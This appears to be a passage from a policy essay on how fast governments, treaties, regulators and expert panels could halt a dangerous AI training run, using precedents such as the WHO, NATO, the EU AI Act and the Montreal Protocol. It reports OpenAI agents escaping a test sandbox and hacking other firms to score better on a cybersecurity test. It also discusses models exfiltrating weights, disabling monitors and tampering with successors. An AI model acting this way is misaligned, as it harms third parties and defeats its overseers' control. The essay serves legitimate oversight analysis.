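The test ban gives a rough idea of how long that could take. Governments took about 32 months from the start of negotiations to the General Assembly's adoption of a text. At that pace, an AI treaty started now would be ready to sign in August 2029. That is also when Chan and colleagues' estimate would put research at ten times today's pace, if OpenAI fully automated its research by its 2028 target date. Both dates are very uncertain, but the comparison favors the treaty because it leaves out ratification and the hiring of inspectors. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes Anthropic as saying that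 verification regimes for earlier technologies took decades to build and "We don't have that long."

### How fast a government and a company acted in 2026

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its newest and most capable models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers, and did so late that evening, Fortune (2026) reported. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

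The department used its powers over exports, which also apply when a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known time the United States had used export controls in this way. Nobody had to negotiate a new power or call a vote, and a product with hundreds of millions of users went offline within hours.

The government was also fairly quick to reverse the order. In late June it let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June the department withdrew the restrictions altogether. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the whole episode lasted 18 days.

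However, the hours between the letter and the shutdown were only the last part of the decision delay. The government was worried that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards (jailbreaking), and nobody has published when it first learned of the problem. It had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and Amodei had resisted, according to a Politico report that Bove (2026) cites in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

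Anthropic says the order was a mistake. According to the company, the letter contained no specific details, the government offered only verbal evidence, and the technique had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. The company had a commercial interest in saying so. If it was right, though, the government was fast partly because it did not check its evidence carefully. A mistaken order does limited damage if the same department can cancel it with another letter, but a company that expects mistaken orders has a reason to delay reporting problems.

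The order also restricted who could use finished models, but it did not stop Anthropic from training new ones, which a halt to successor training would have to do.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

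A company can stop sooner than any government could make it stop, because it has the logs and controls the chips and does not have to wait for an outside report or a legal order. But Altman did not say when the pause began or how long it lasted, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly OpenAI reacted or whether it stopped for long enough to fix the problem. OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume.

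### Why Washington might not want a treaty

Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, argues that the obstacle to international governance is a lack of interest more than a lack of good designs. Most of the leading models come from the United States, which also controls much of the supply of advanced chips. It could mostly change how companies build or use AI through its own federal and state institutions. It might want manufacturing, intelligence or military bases from other countries, but Leicht sees little that it wants from them on AI regulation. Under a treaty, the United States would therefore share a power it already has and get little in return.

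Checking compliance would also risk exposing both leading powers' AI secrets. Inspectors might need access to a model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which are enough to copy the model) or to details of how a company trained it. Researchers have made progress on verification, but Leicht doubts that two very suspicious governments would trust the methods. Smaller countries have little to bargain with, and the leading powers may suspect them of using a treaty to catch up.

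Leicht argues that governments are still working out what AI means for them, and that their priorities change during negotiations as their views do. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law that few politicians cared about. Once AI became a major economic question, heads of government took over, reopened compromises that officials had already reached, and almost stopped the law from passing. A treaty would be even harder to agree on if the main concern was deepfakes when talks began and military power by the time they ended. Faster AI progress would make this worse by giving governments more reasons to change their minds before signing.

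The essay appears to date from 2025, and American policy has changed slightly since. The United States has agreed to regular talks on AI with China, so it now wants at least some information from its main rival. But Donald Trump's rejection of global AI regulation in November fits Leicht's view of treaties.

Chatham House, a foreign-affairs institute in London, agrees that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry through a treaty when it can regulate at home. But it disputes another part of the case for national control, that host governments know what their AI companies are doing. These governments often lack the experts, computing power and legal authority to evaluate a company's models or force it to disclose information. In 2023 Britain promised its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which is a large sum for such an agency, but Chatham House estimates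 that the major companies spend more than that in a week.

The host state has better access than a committee in Geneva would, because it can send officials to the building and, where the law allows, demand documents. Bove reports that since the June dispute, Anthropic has also promised to let American officials test its most advanced models before release. Such testing helps with finished products but, like the testing that the Call for Control asks for, it can miss the training of successor models.

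### Deterrence between rivals

When each government decides for itself, it still has to worry about what the others will decide. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), expect rival powers to restrain each other by threatening sabotage. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, another could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on the training run and, if those failed, escalate as far as bombing the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that the major powers are already in this position.

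Deterrence has an advantage in speed because a state that feels threatened can act without anyone else's vote. It also addresses the problem of rivals, which national regulation alone does not, because each government would have to consider how others might react before letting a dangerous run continue.

The difficulty is knowing when to act. Seismic stations can pick up a nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, but a better training method may produce no visible sign outside the company. METR needed eleven weeks to measure Anthropic's progress even with inside access, and a foreign intelligence service would probably know less and take longer. Waiting for good evidence might take too long, but acting on weak evidence could mean attacking a nuclear-armed state over an ordinary training run. To avoid being attacked by mistake, a government might have to let its rival inspect its data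 centres, and the two would then need an agreement on inspections after all.

### What one country's halt cannot do

Without deterrence or an agreement, a national halt binds only one country's companies. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China at AI's current pace of progress, and it stops its companies while the Chinese ones continue. The Chinese companies would catch up in six months at today's pace, but at ten times that pace they would catch up in about 18 days, which is how long the Commerce Department's order lasted. Rapid progress would therefore make a single government reluctant to stop its companies, just as it makes a council too slow.

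People inside the industry see the same problem between companies. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI firms signed a 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which says that no company can realistically slow down alone and asks the US government to support an international framework, Axios reports. If the signatories are right, the government could solve part of the problem by stopping all American companies at once, but it would still have to consider competition from China.

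The host state also has a conflict of interest. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is now tied to expectations about AI. A president who ordered a long halt would risk a crash at home, while much of the harm from letting a dangerous run continue might fall on people in other countries, who cannot vote in American elections. Leicht accepts that international action would best prevent many of AI's largest harms, but argues that governments won't manage it in advance.

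A government that wants to stop something may not succeed. The New York Times reported in early December 2026 that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, which protects most digital communication, and to leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In their joint statement of 5 December, they didn't announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against misuse of their models. Discussions may well be continuing, so this may not be a final refusal. Still, this episode and Amodei's resistance over Fable suggest that a national government can count on a quick result only when it gives a binding order.

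It is unclear what that order would be for a training run. The June directive worked because foreigners were using the models. A run that American staff carry out in an American data centre, for use inside the company, may involve no export. The government might find another law, but the company could challenge it in court, and the run might continue in the meantime.

Passing a new law takes time as well. According to Chatham House, Britain's government came to power promising AI regulation but has since concentrated on attracting American investment. The EU took years to negotiate its AI Act. It is therefore misleading to compare the June order, which used an existing power, with twelve years of talks about a new treaty. National laws should be compared with treaties, and emergency orders with Security Council votes. The gap is then smaller than it first appears, but national governments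 are probably still faster in both cases, because persuading one legislature is easier than persuading a hundred, and a single department can act without a vote.

### Whether a crisis would speed up diplomacy

Governments might also behave differently after a disaster. Chatham House argues that a serious AI crisis could "compress decision timelines" and weaken vetoes, because the harm from doing nothing would become too obvious to ignore. It cites the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the 2008 financial crisis as precedents.

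The timing of past international responses gives this argument some support. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Five months later, governments adopted two conventions, one on early warning of nuclear accidents and the other on helping affected countries. The first came into force in October, which is remarkably fast for a treaty. But these conventions deal with what happens after an accident, and no international body gained the power to shut down a reactor. New rules took longer after the financial crisis. G20 leaders met two months after Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, but regulators did not publish the main new standards for bank capital until December 2010.

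Syria is a better example of a crisis weakening a veto. On 21 August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States threatened military strikes. American and Russian negotiators agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons on 14 September, and the Security Council adopted it unanimously on 27 September, although Russia blocked other resolutions on Syria both before and after. But the resolution came 37 days after the attack, and AI advancing at ten times today's pace would make about as much progress in 37 days as it now makes in a year.

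Smaller shocks may not be enough. ABC News reports that, according to activists, armed drones able to strike targets on their own have already appeared in some conflicts. Russia still did not accept the word "negotiate". The governments that would have had to give way wanted those weapons for themselves. After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, governments held meetings and set up new talks but gave no international body the power to stop a run.

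Unlike a reactor accident, an AI crisis might also come too late to prompt a useful agreement. After Chernobyl, the other reactors did not become more powerful while diplomats wrote the conventions. If a software feedback loop were already under way, AI models could improve a great deal between the first visible disaster and the first draft of an agreement.

Leicht disagrees with Chatham House less than it seems. Both expect international agreements on AI to come out of crises, and both worry about the quality of agreements that leaders make under pressure. Leicht cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning, because politicians settled it in the anger after the First World War and sidelined their experts. Leicht considers the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme a better model. It dealt with one narrow danger and won the support of the United States, China and Russia, though it did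 not last.

Leicht therefore wants researchers to prepare short proposals now, so that leaders could adopt them, in whole or in part, at a crisis meeting. This would save drafting time, but the leaders would still have to meet and agree while the run continued, unless they had already decided who could stop it in the meantime.

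## The case for delegated emergency powers

States can agree in advance to let one official or a small body order a temporary halt before their leaders can meet. Under such a delegated emergency power, member states give up the chance to block the first order, but they vote afterwards on whether to confirm or lift it.

Delegating emergency powers shortens only one part of the delay between a problem and a shutdown. Suppose a company takes three weeks to notice and report a problem, a council takes 30 days to meet and agree, and the shutdown takes one more day, for a total of 52 days. If an official could decide in one day instead, the total would fall to 23 days, most of them spent noticing and reporting the problem. If AI research were moving at ten times today's pace, it would make about seven and a half months of progress at today's rate before the shutdown, instead of 17.

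### What the states would have to settle

The power needs a trigger, because an official who could halt any run for any reason would have enormous leverage over a valuable industry. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, design a system for stopping training runs that exceed a set amount of computing, measured in FLOP. They prefer this limit to testing what a model can do, because tests can't reveal dangers that nobody thought to look for. They suggest that an expert panel revise the limit regularly as software improves.

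The trigger for emergency powers should be an event, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside computer or switching off the software that monitors it. A company with good logs could confirm such an event within hours. A computing limit is a good way to choose which runs to watch, but it would make a poor emergency trigger because a large run is not in itself an emergency and even a small run can go badly wrong. The speed multiple would also make a poor trigger, because METR needed eleven weeks to estimate it at one company.

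The order also needs to specify what it halts. Halting the main run would achieve little if thousands of copies of the current model kept designing experiments, so the order would also have to cover those copies and any further training of the same model. It could leave customers unaffected, unlike the June order against Anthropic.

Pausing a training run does little technical damage, and the company mainly loses time. Companies save copies of a model at regular intervals during training, and runs often stop and restart because chips fail. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. The pause order should also require the company to keep the weights and logs so that investigators can find out what happened.

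A time limit, such as 14 days, reduces the harm from a mistaken halt and lets the official act on weaker evidence than a permanent ban would need. If only one alarm in ten is real, the nine false alarms cause 126 days of unnecessary idleness for each real emergency caught. That would be worthwhile if the emergency is a model escaping human control, but not if it is a minor software flaw.

When the 14 days are over, a second default applies. Suppose the five states from the opening example review the halt, and three want the run to resume while two do not. If the halt lapses unless a majority extends it, the run resumes, but if the halt continues until four members vote to lift it, the run stays off. If these decisions required consensus instead, the host state alone could end the halt under the first rule by refusing to extend it, and a rival alone could prolong it under the second by refusing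 to lift it.

Finally, someone has to switch off the chips. Each member could pass a law requiring a named ministry to order the halt as soon as the international official declares one, without a new cabinet decision. The June order took effect within hours, so this step can be quick where the legal power exists. Al Ramiah and colleagues go further and propose chips that shut down remotely or automatically when a large cluster exceeds its limit, though they acknowledge some of this hardware isn't ready.

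### Emergencies at the World Health Organization

The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) has had a similar power since 2007. Under the International Health Regulations, which cover 196 states, the Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern. An emergency committee of outside experts advises on whether an outbreak qualifies and what countries should do about it, but the Director-General decides. In July 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox although the committee had not reached agreement. The affected country's government cannot veto a declaration, but if it disagrees, it has 48 hours to settle the matter with the Director-General before the question goes to the committee.

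Delays have varied widely under the same power. The last column of the table shows how long the AI progress made during each delay would take at today's pace, assuming automated research is ten times as fast.

| Outbreak | Reported | Committee first met | Emergency declared | Total delay | Equivalent AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu | 18 April 2009 | 25 April | 25 April | 7 days | 10 weeks |
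| Ebola in West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 6 August | 8 August | 138 days | 3.8 years |
| Covid-19 | 31 December 2019 | 22 January | 30 January | 30 days | 10 months |

Margaret Chan was WHO Director-General in both 2009 and 2014, and the rules were the same. The emergency committee caused little delay in either year. Chan declared the swine flu emergency on the day of the committee's first meeting, which WHO dates to 25 April. In 2014 the committee met for two days and Chan declared the Ebola emergency the next morning, but by then almost 1,000 people had died. Nearly all of the delay in 2014 came before she convened the committee. Critics had accused WHO of overreacting to swine flu, which may have made it more cautious about Ebola.

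In 2020 the committee caused some of the delay. Its members met on 22 and 23 January, were divided, and recommended waiting. They met again a week later and agreed on declaring an emergency, which Tedros did the same day. Confirmed cases rose that week from about 580 to about 7,800, partly because China was testing more people. The rules allowed Tedros to act without the committee's agreement, as he later did for mpox.

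The most recent case is the closest to the remedy for AI. On 17 May 2026, after consulting the affected countries, Tedros declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The committee's advice, which WHO published five days later, supported the declaration. The committee reviewed the emergency again on 18 August, and Tedros extended it six days later, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). An official can therefore act first and have experts check the decision afterwards, at least when the affected governments don't object.

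However, a declaration does not compel any state to act. The measures that come with it are "temporary recommendations", which the Regulations define as non-binding advice. In January 2020 WHO advised against restricting travel, and dozens of countries restricted it anyway. The independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 called February 2020 a lost month, because many governments waited to see what would happen. An AI official with only this power could warn every government about a dangerous run but could not require anyone to stop it.

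The latest amendments added a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency, but its recommendations aren't binding either. The amendments came into force on 19 September 2025, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025), more than 15 months after governments adopted them.

The way the amendments took effect is more useful for AI. They bound every state that had not rejected them by 19 July 2025, whereas most treaties bind a state only after it ratifies them. An AI agreement could use this method to update its triggers without years of ratification. But South Centre (2025), a policy organisation set up by developing countries, notes that the United States and a few other states rejected the amendments, mainly on grounds of sovereignty. An opt-out rule saves time with governments that don't object to the change, and the United States would probably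 object to an AI rule much more strongly than to a health one.

### Rules for a decision that takes minutes

NATO's governing body, the North Atlantic Council, decides by consensus of 32 members, but a military jet can cross a small country in minutes. The allies therefore approve rules in advance that let air defence commanders send up fighters to identify and escort an intruder without calling a meeting. Crews on alert can usually take off within about 15 minutes.

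Estonia and NATO said that three Russian fighters spent about 12 minutes in Estonian airspace on 19 September 2025, which Russia denied. Italian jets stationed in Estonia went up to meet them. The North Atlantic Council discussed the incident four days later. It could wait that long because sending up the jets did not require a Council vote.

Advance approval is easier to give for reversible steps, such as following and escorting a plane, than for irreversible ones. Governments have been reluctant to decide beforehand whether to shoot a plane down. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. In peacetime, decisions about hijacked civilian aircraft generally remain with national governments. States drafting an AI agreement could divide powers similarly, letting the official pause a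 run but leaving any order to delete a model to the members.

NATO's arrangement is easier than one for AI would be, for two reasons. First, NATO members can all see the same intruding plane on radar, whereas the evidence about a training run sits inside a company and may take expert knowledge to interpret. Second, NATO members have agreed to let a commander act quickly against outsiders, but an official under an AI agreement might have to act against its most powerful member.

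### The European Commission's powers over AI

The EU's 27 member states have already given the European Commission, their joint executive, some direct authority over companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these companies since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

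The Commission can demand documents, and it can test a model itself or hire experts to do so. It may ask for as much access as the company's own employees have, including access to the weights (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, 2026). If it finds a serious risk, it can request that the company reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it (European Commission, *Article 93*). Companies that fail to comply risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026). Giving the Commission misleading answers can also lead to a fine.

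The Commission can even use emergency powers before opening formal proceedings. When there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning evidence that at first sight points to a breach of the law. In an ordinary case, it must give the company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. The regulation doesn't require member states to confirm an interim order, and its clause on these orders sets no expiry date. A company that wanted an order lifted would therefore have to persuade the Commission or go to court.

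This power would be much less useful against successor training, because keeping a model out of the European market doesn't stop an American company from using it at home to build the next one. The AI Act also exempts research, and lawyers disagree about what the exemption covers. Some argue that it puts testing beyond the law's reach, writes Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. People familiar with the Commission's plans say that an incident during internal research could still count as a failure to assess risks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

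In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The disclosures gave the Commission a reason to use its new powers. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. More than 30 companies received one. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name them but said the safety questions had not gone to every developer because the Commission was already in close contact with some.

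On 11 September a spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By mid-October it had sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. In November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it was pressing both companies for more details, including the number of incidents and where in the EU they had caused harm. Formal investigations could open in December, but might slip to January. On 6 December, Stanciuc reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

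The period from OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July to 6 December is 138 days, as long as WHO took to declare the Ebola emergency in 2014. While the Commission was still reviewing correspondence, AI advancing at ten times today's pace would have made progress that would now take almost four years.

The Commission had no enforcement powers for the first 12 of those days. It was also investigating breaches that had already ended, and an investigation has to be thorough for its findings to survive in court. The 138 days therefore don't show how fast it could issue an emergency order, only that months can pass before a regulator with strong legal powers has the facts it wants. Staffing is probably one reason, since only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before enforcement began, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Another may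 be that the Commission started with informal talks and used its legal power to demand documents only after those provided voluntarily had disappointed it.

### How the power could fail

If research moved at ten times today's pace, a two-week halt would let a competitor make up more than three quarters of a six-month lead, measured at today's pace. An official with a grudge, or with friends in another company or government, could therefore do a lot of damage with a single order.

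WHO faced suspicions of favouritism after the 2009 swine flu emergency. It kept the names of most emergency committee members secret until the emergency ended in August 2010, and by then journalists had found that drug companies had paid some of its advisers on pandemic flu. An independent review in 2011 found no evidence of misconduct. WHO could have avoided some of the suspicion by publishing the members' names and interests from the start.

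An AI official should therefore have to publish reasons and any conflicts of interest within a day or so, leaving out trade secrets. An independent review after every halt could recommend compensating a company harmed by a bad order, or removing the official who gave it. The agreement could also require a second signature from an official of a different bloc, which would make favouritism harder but give one more person a veto. Halting every company doing comparable successor training would be fairer, since nobody would gain from a rival's pause, but it would make each false alarm far more expensive.

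An official who fails to use emergency powers may be a bigger danger than one who abuses them. The Associated Press reported in 2015 that WHO staff had discussed declaring an Ebola emergency in June 2014, two months before the organisation did so, but worried about angering the governments of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone and hurting their economies. These are among the world's poorer and less powerful states. An official who halted an American or Chinese training run would offend a government that probably pays a large part of the organisation's budget and could block the official's second term.

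A long term without reappointment would remove one of these pressures. The agreement could also have the halt begin automatically 24 hours after a company or an inspector confirmed a listed event, unless the official refused it in writing and explained why. Doing nothing would then no longer be the safe choice for the official's career. The 2015 Iran agreement had a somewhat similar provision, under which sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted otherwise.

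But automatic halts give companies a reason to avoid confirming incidents. KIberblick notes that the AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but that OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about one incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. The Commission declined to say when OpenAI had reported it. An emergency agreement would need a reporting deadline measured in hours and a penalty for missing it that is harsher than a two-week halt. On-site inspectors who can report incidents themselves would also help.

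An official who is willing to issue an emergency order still needs others to obey it. The WHO can only advise, and the Commission's strongest penalties depend on a company wanting to do business in Europe. National laws that give the order automatic effect would solve this problem in the states that pass them, as long as their governments don't repeal them during a crisis. Remote shutdown built into the chips would be harder to evade, but it would be an obvious target for hackers, and it is hard to imagine the US or Chinese government giving a foreign official the power to shut down its data centres.

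If the host government refuses to cooperate, the order works only as a warning. Other members could then deny the company customers and chips, or exclude any model it trained in defiance of the halt. This might sway a company that sells worldwide, but it would have little effect on a government that wanted the model for its army. The emergency power therefore mainly speeds up action among states that have already agreed to stop when told to, and neither the United States nor China has agreed to that.

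American policy may become more flexible. Uuk relays a Financial Times report that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, and that the EU is renewing its push for a global pact. But a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, and giving a foreign official control over American companies would be among the hardest provisions to pass.

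Emergency powers also tend to outlast the emergency. Chan declared an emergency over polio on 5 May 2014 and asked the committee to reassess it every three months. The committee held its 45th meeting in May 2026, and the temporary recommendations are still being renewed, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*. Each set of recommendations expires after three months unless the Director-General extends it. The Regulations also set an outer limit at the second annual meeting of WHO's members after the declaration, which for polio was in 2015. Polio is still spreading, so the renewals may be sensible, but they show that an expiry date achieves little when the official who declared the emergency can also extend it.

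Automatic expiry works better if the official who orders a halt needs others to agree to extend it, and if later extensions need a larger majority. In South Africa, a state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless parliament extends it. A simple majority is enough for the first extension, but each later one needs 60%. A council of five could let the official order the first 14 days, then require three votes for another month and four for anything beyond that.

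The opposite risk is that a halt ends while the danger remains. A company might hand over its logs on the thirteenth day and wait for the council to split. To prevent this, the 14 days could begin only when inspectors have full access to the model and its records, so that stalling would prolong the halt. The inspectors would then have two weeks to work out what the model had done and whether it was likely to do it again. Without their findings, the members would have to rely mostly on the company and the official, who would both be defending their own decisions.

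## The case for standing expert committees

Governments could keep a standing committee of AI experts, so that they don't have to assemble one after an alarm. Its members would follow the leading companies all year. When a run went wrong, they would already know what the current model could do, what the company had promised and how its last tests had turned out.

An expert can understand without a briefing why it matters that a model switched off its monitoring software, while an ambassador may need days to learn this. Twenty specialists can also hold a video call at short notice. If they serve in a personal capacity, they don't need instructions from their governments. Russia's chief delegate at the autonomous-weapons talks reportedly lacked such instructions.

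### Reporting, raising an alarm and deciding

How much time a committee saves depends on what governments let it do. A reporting committee publishes its assessment and leaves the response to governments. An alarm committee can start a procedure, for example by making a finding that obliges a council to meet. A deciding committee can order a halt itself.

In the earlier example, a halt took 52 days. The company took 21 days to notice and report the problem, and the council took 30 to decide. Suppose the council spends 10 of its 30 days on briefings, 5 on getting its members together, and 15 on instructions and bargaining.

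| What the committee may do | Time to decide | Total delay | Progress in that time, at ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no committee | 30 days | 52 days | 17 months |
| Report to the council | 20 days | 42 days | 14 months |
| Make the council meet at once | 15 days | 37 days | 12 months |
| Decide by itself, in three days | 3 days | 25 days | 8 months |

The split of the 30 days between briefing governments and bargaining among them is a guess, but the bargaining probably does take longer. Only a panel with the power to decide avoids the bargaining.

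### Panels that report

The best-known reporting panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), is very slow. Its sixth round of assessments began in 2015 and ended with a final report in March 2023. Scientists write the reports, but government delegates approve the summaries line by line. The last approval session of that round, in Interlaken, Switzerland, took seven days instead of the planned five. Even a special report on 1.5°C of warming, which governments asked for in December 2015, took almost three years.

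Line-by-line approval makes it harder for governments to dismiss the findings later, because they have agreed to every sentence. The delay is also less of a problem for climate scientists than for AI researchers, since the physics doesn't change while they write. If an AI panel had taken as long over a report published today, it would have started work in mid-2019, a year before OpenAI released GPT-3.

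The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, does not require government approval. About 30 countries nominate advisers who comment on the drafts, but the chair and the writers decide the final text. The first full report came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Bengio's team decided that a yearly report was too slow for the field, so it also published two shorter updates, in October and November 2025. The updates came out about six weeks apart, which is very quick for an international scientific assessment. But if AI progressed ten times faster than it does today, six weeks would bring about 14 months of progress at today's pace.

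The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI works on a yearly schedule. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 but didn't appoint its 40 members until February 2026, with the United States voting against. The panel presented its first report in July 2026, at a UN meeting in Geneva that drew delegations from 163 countries, according to Stokel-Walker. Choosing the members took nearly half of the eleven months between the panel's creation and its first report, but a standing panel faces that delay only at the beginning. The panel is not allowed to tell governments what to do, and it doesn't cover military AI.

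The UN panel's independence is also in dispute. Tech Policy Press ran a critique arguing that the panel's first report does not establish it. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the panel's creation, told Stokel-Walker that the only scheduled chance to review the panel's mandate comes in 2027 or 2028. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so the panel could still be limited to yearly reports when that system arrives. Member states can propose a new resolution at any time, as Oweke points out, but doing so would reopen an agreement that took a long time to negotiate.

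### Panels whose findings start a procedure

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals destroying the ozone layer, gives its experts much more influence. Its assessment panels review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. The member states can then make "adjustments" based on these reviews, which tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers.

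Members of the *Montreal Protocol* must first try to reach consensus on an adjustment. They can adopt it by a two-thirds vote only if that fails. At first, that majority also had to account for at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals. An amendment agreed in London in 1990 replaced this condition, according to the text published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme. The two-thirds must now include a majority of the developing countries that have extra time to comply and a majority of the other countries.

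Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol take effect without fresh ratification. They bind every member, including any that voted against them, six months after the UN circulates them, unless the members set another date (*Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*). By contrast, the United States could reject the latest amendments to the WHO's health regulations under that body's opt-out rule.

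At their London meeting, the Montreal Protocol's members adopted both adjustments and an ordinary treaty amendment. The adjustments, adopted on 29 June 1990, came into force on 7 March 1991, just over eight months later (*Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). The London Amendment, which needed ratification, came into force on 10 August 1992, after more than 25 months, and only for the states that had ratified it (*Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone*). Later adjustments took about as long or longer. The set adopted on 7 December 1995 took effect on 5 August 1996 (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*, 1996), and the 1992 set took ten months.

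Eight months also understates the delay, because members must receive a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that votes on it. Going from proposal to legal force therefore takes about 14 months, in which AI advancing at ten times today's pace would make almost 12 years of progress at today's rate. That is too slow to stop a training run, but the method would suit changing rules, such as the FLOP limit above which a run needs attention, especially if an AI treaty cut both six-month periods to a few weeks. It wouldn't help with a danger that the original rules had missed, since the Protocol's members cannot add a new chemical by adjustment.

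The United States and China would care a great deal about the voting rule. If an AI treaty copied the Protocol's original condition but weighted votes by computing power instead of chemical consumption, the United States would get a veto, because it has most of the world's AI computing power. That might persuade the United States to join, but China would be unlikely to accept it.

The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, with up to 60 members under the Commission's rules. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert". The Commission may then use its powers to demand documents and test the model.

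An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to act, but it makes inaction harder to defend, since officials would have a reasoned warning from their own experts on file. The panel's larger weakness is that it cannot directly demand anything from a company. If it needs internal documents to confirm a suspicion, it has to ask the Commission to request them, and the Commission's correspondence with OpenAI and Anthropic has already gone on for months.

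### Panels that decide

Governments rarely let international experts make binding decisions, but euro area governments do so for monetary policy. The European Central Bank's Governing Council consists of the heads of the national central banks and six executives, and the EU treaties forbid them to take instructions from any government. With the pandemic disrupting financial markets, they held an unscheduled call on the evening of 18 March 2020, only six days after their previous regular meeting, and agreed to buy €750 billion of bonds.

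The bank had advantages that an AI panel would lack. Governments had already written its main aim, stable prices, into a treaty. Its staff receive market data every day, and it can buy bonds without asking a government to carry out its order. An AI panel would first need an agreed aim, which would be much harder to quantify than inflation. It would also need constant data from inside the companies, and national laws under which its orders took effect automatically.

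A powerful state can also disable a deciding panel without leaving the treaty. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body had seven members who ruled on trade disputes, and their rulings stood unless every government, including the winner, agreed to reject them. The United States objected to how the members used this power and blocked new appointments. By December 2019, too few members remained to hear appeals. The founders of an AI panel could guard against this by letting members stay on until someone replaces them, though a determined government could still withhold funding or refuse to obey the panel's decisions.

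### Who sees inside the companies

Late information delays a committee's decisions, however expert its members are. Tests of finished models don't solve this problem, since they can miss what a model does during the training of its successor. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a model that tampers with its successor while only its developers are using it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face well before the stage at which outsiders usually ran their tests, so those tests could not have caught the incident. Apollo concludes that evaluators need to work inside the companies with the same access as employees, though it is a safety lab that wants to do this kind of work itself.

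Anthropic began such an arrangement in October 2026, giving a team from METR employee-like access (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

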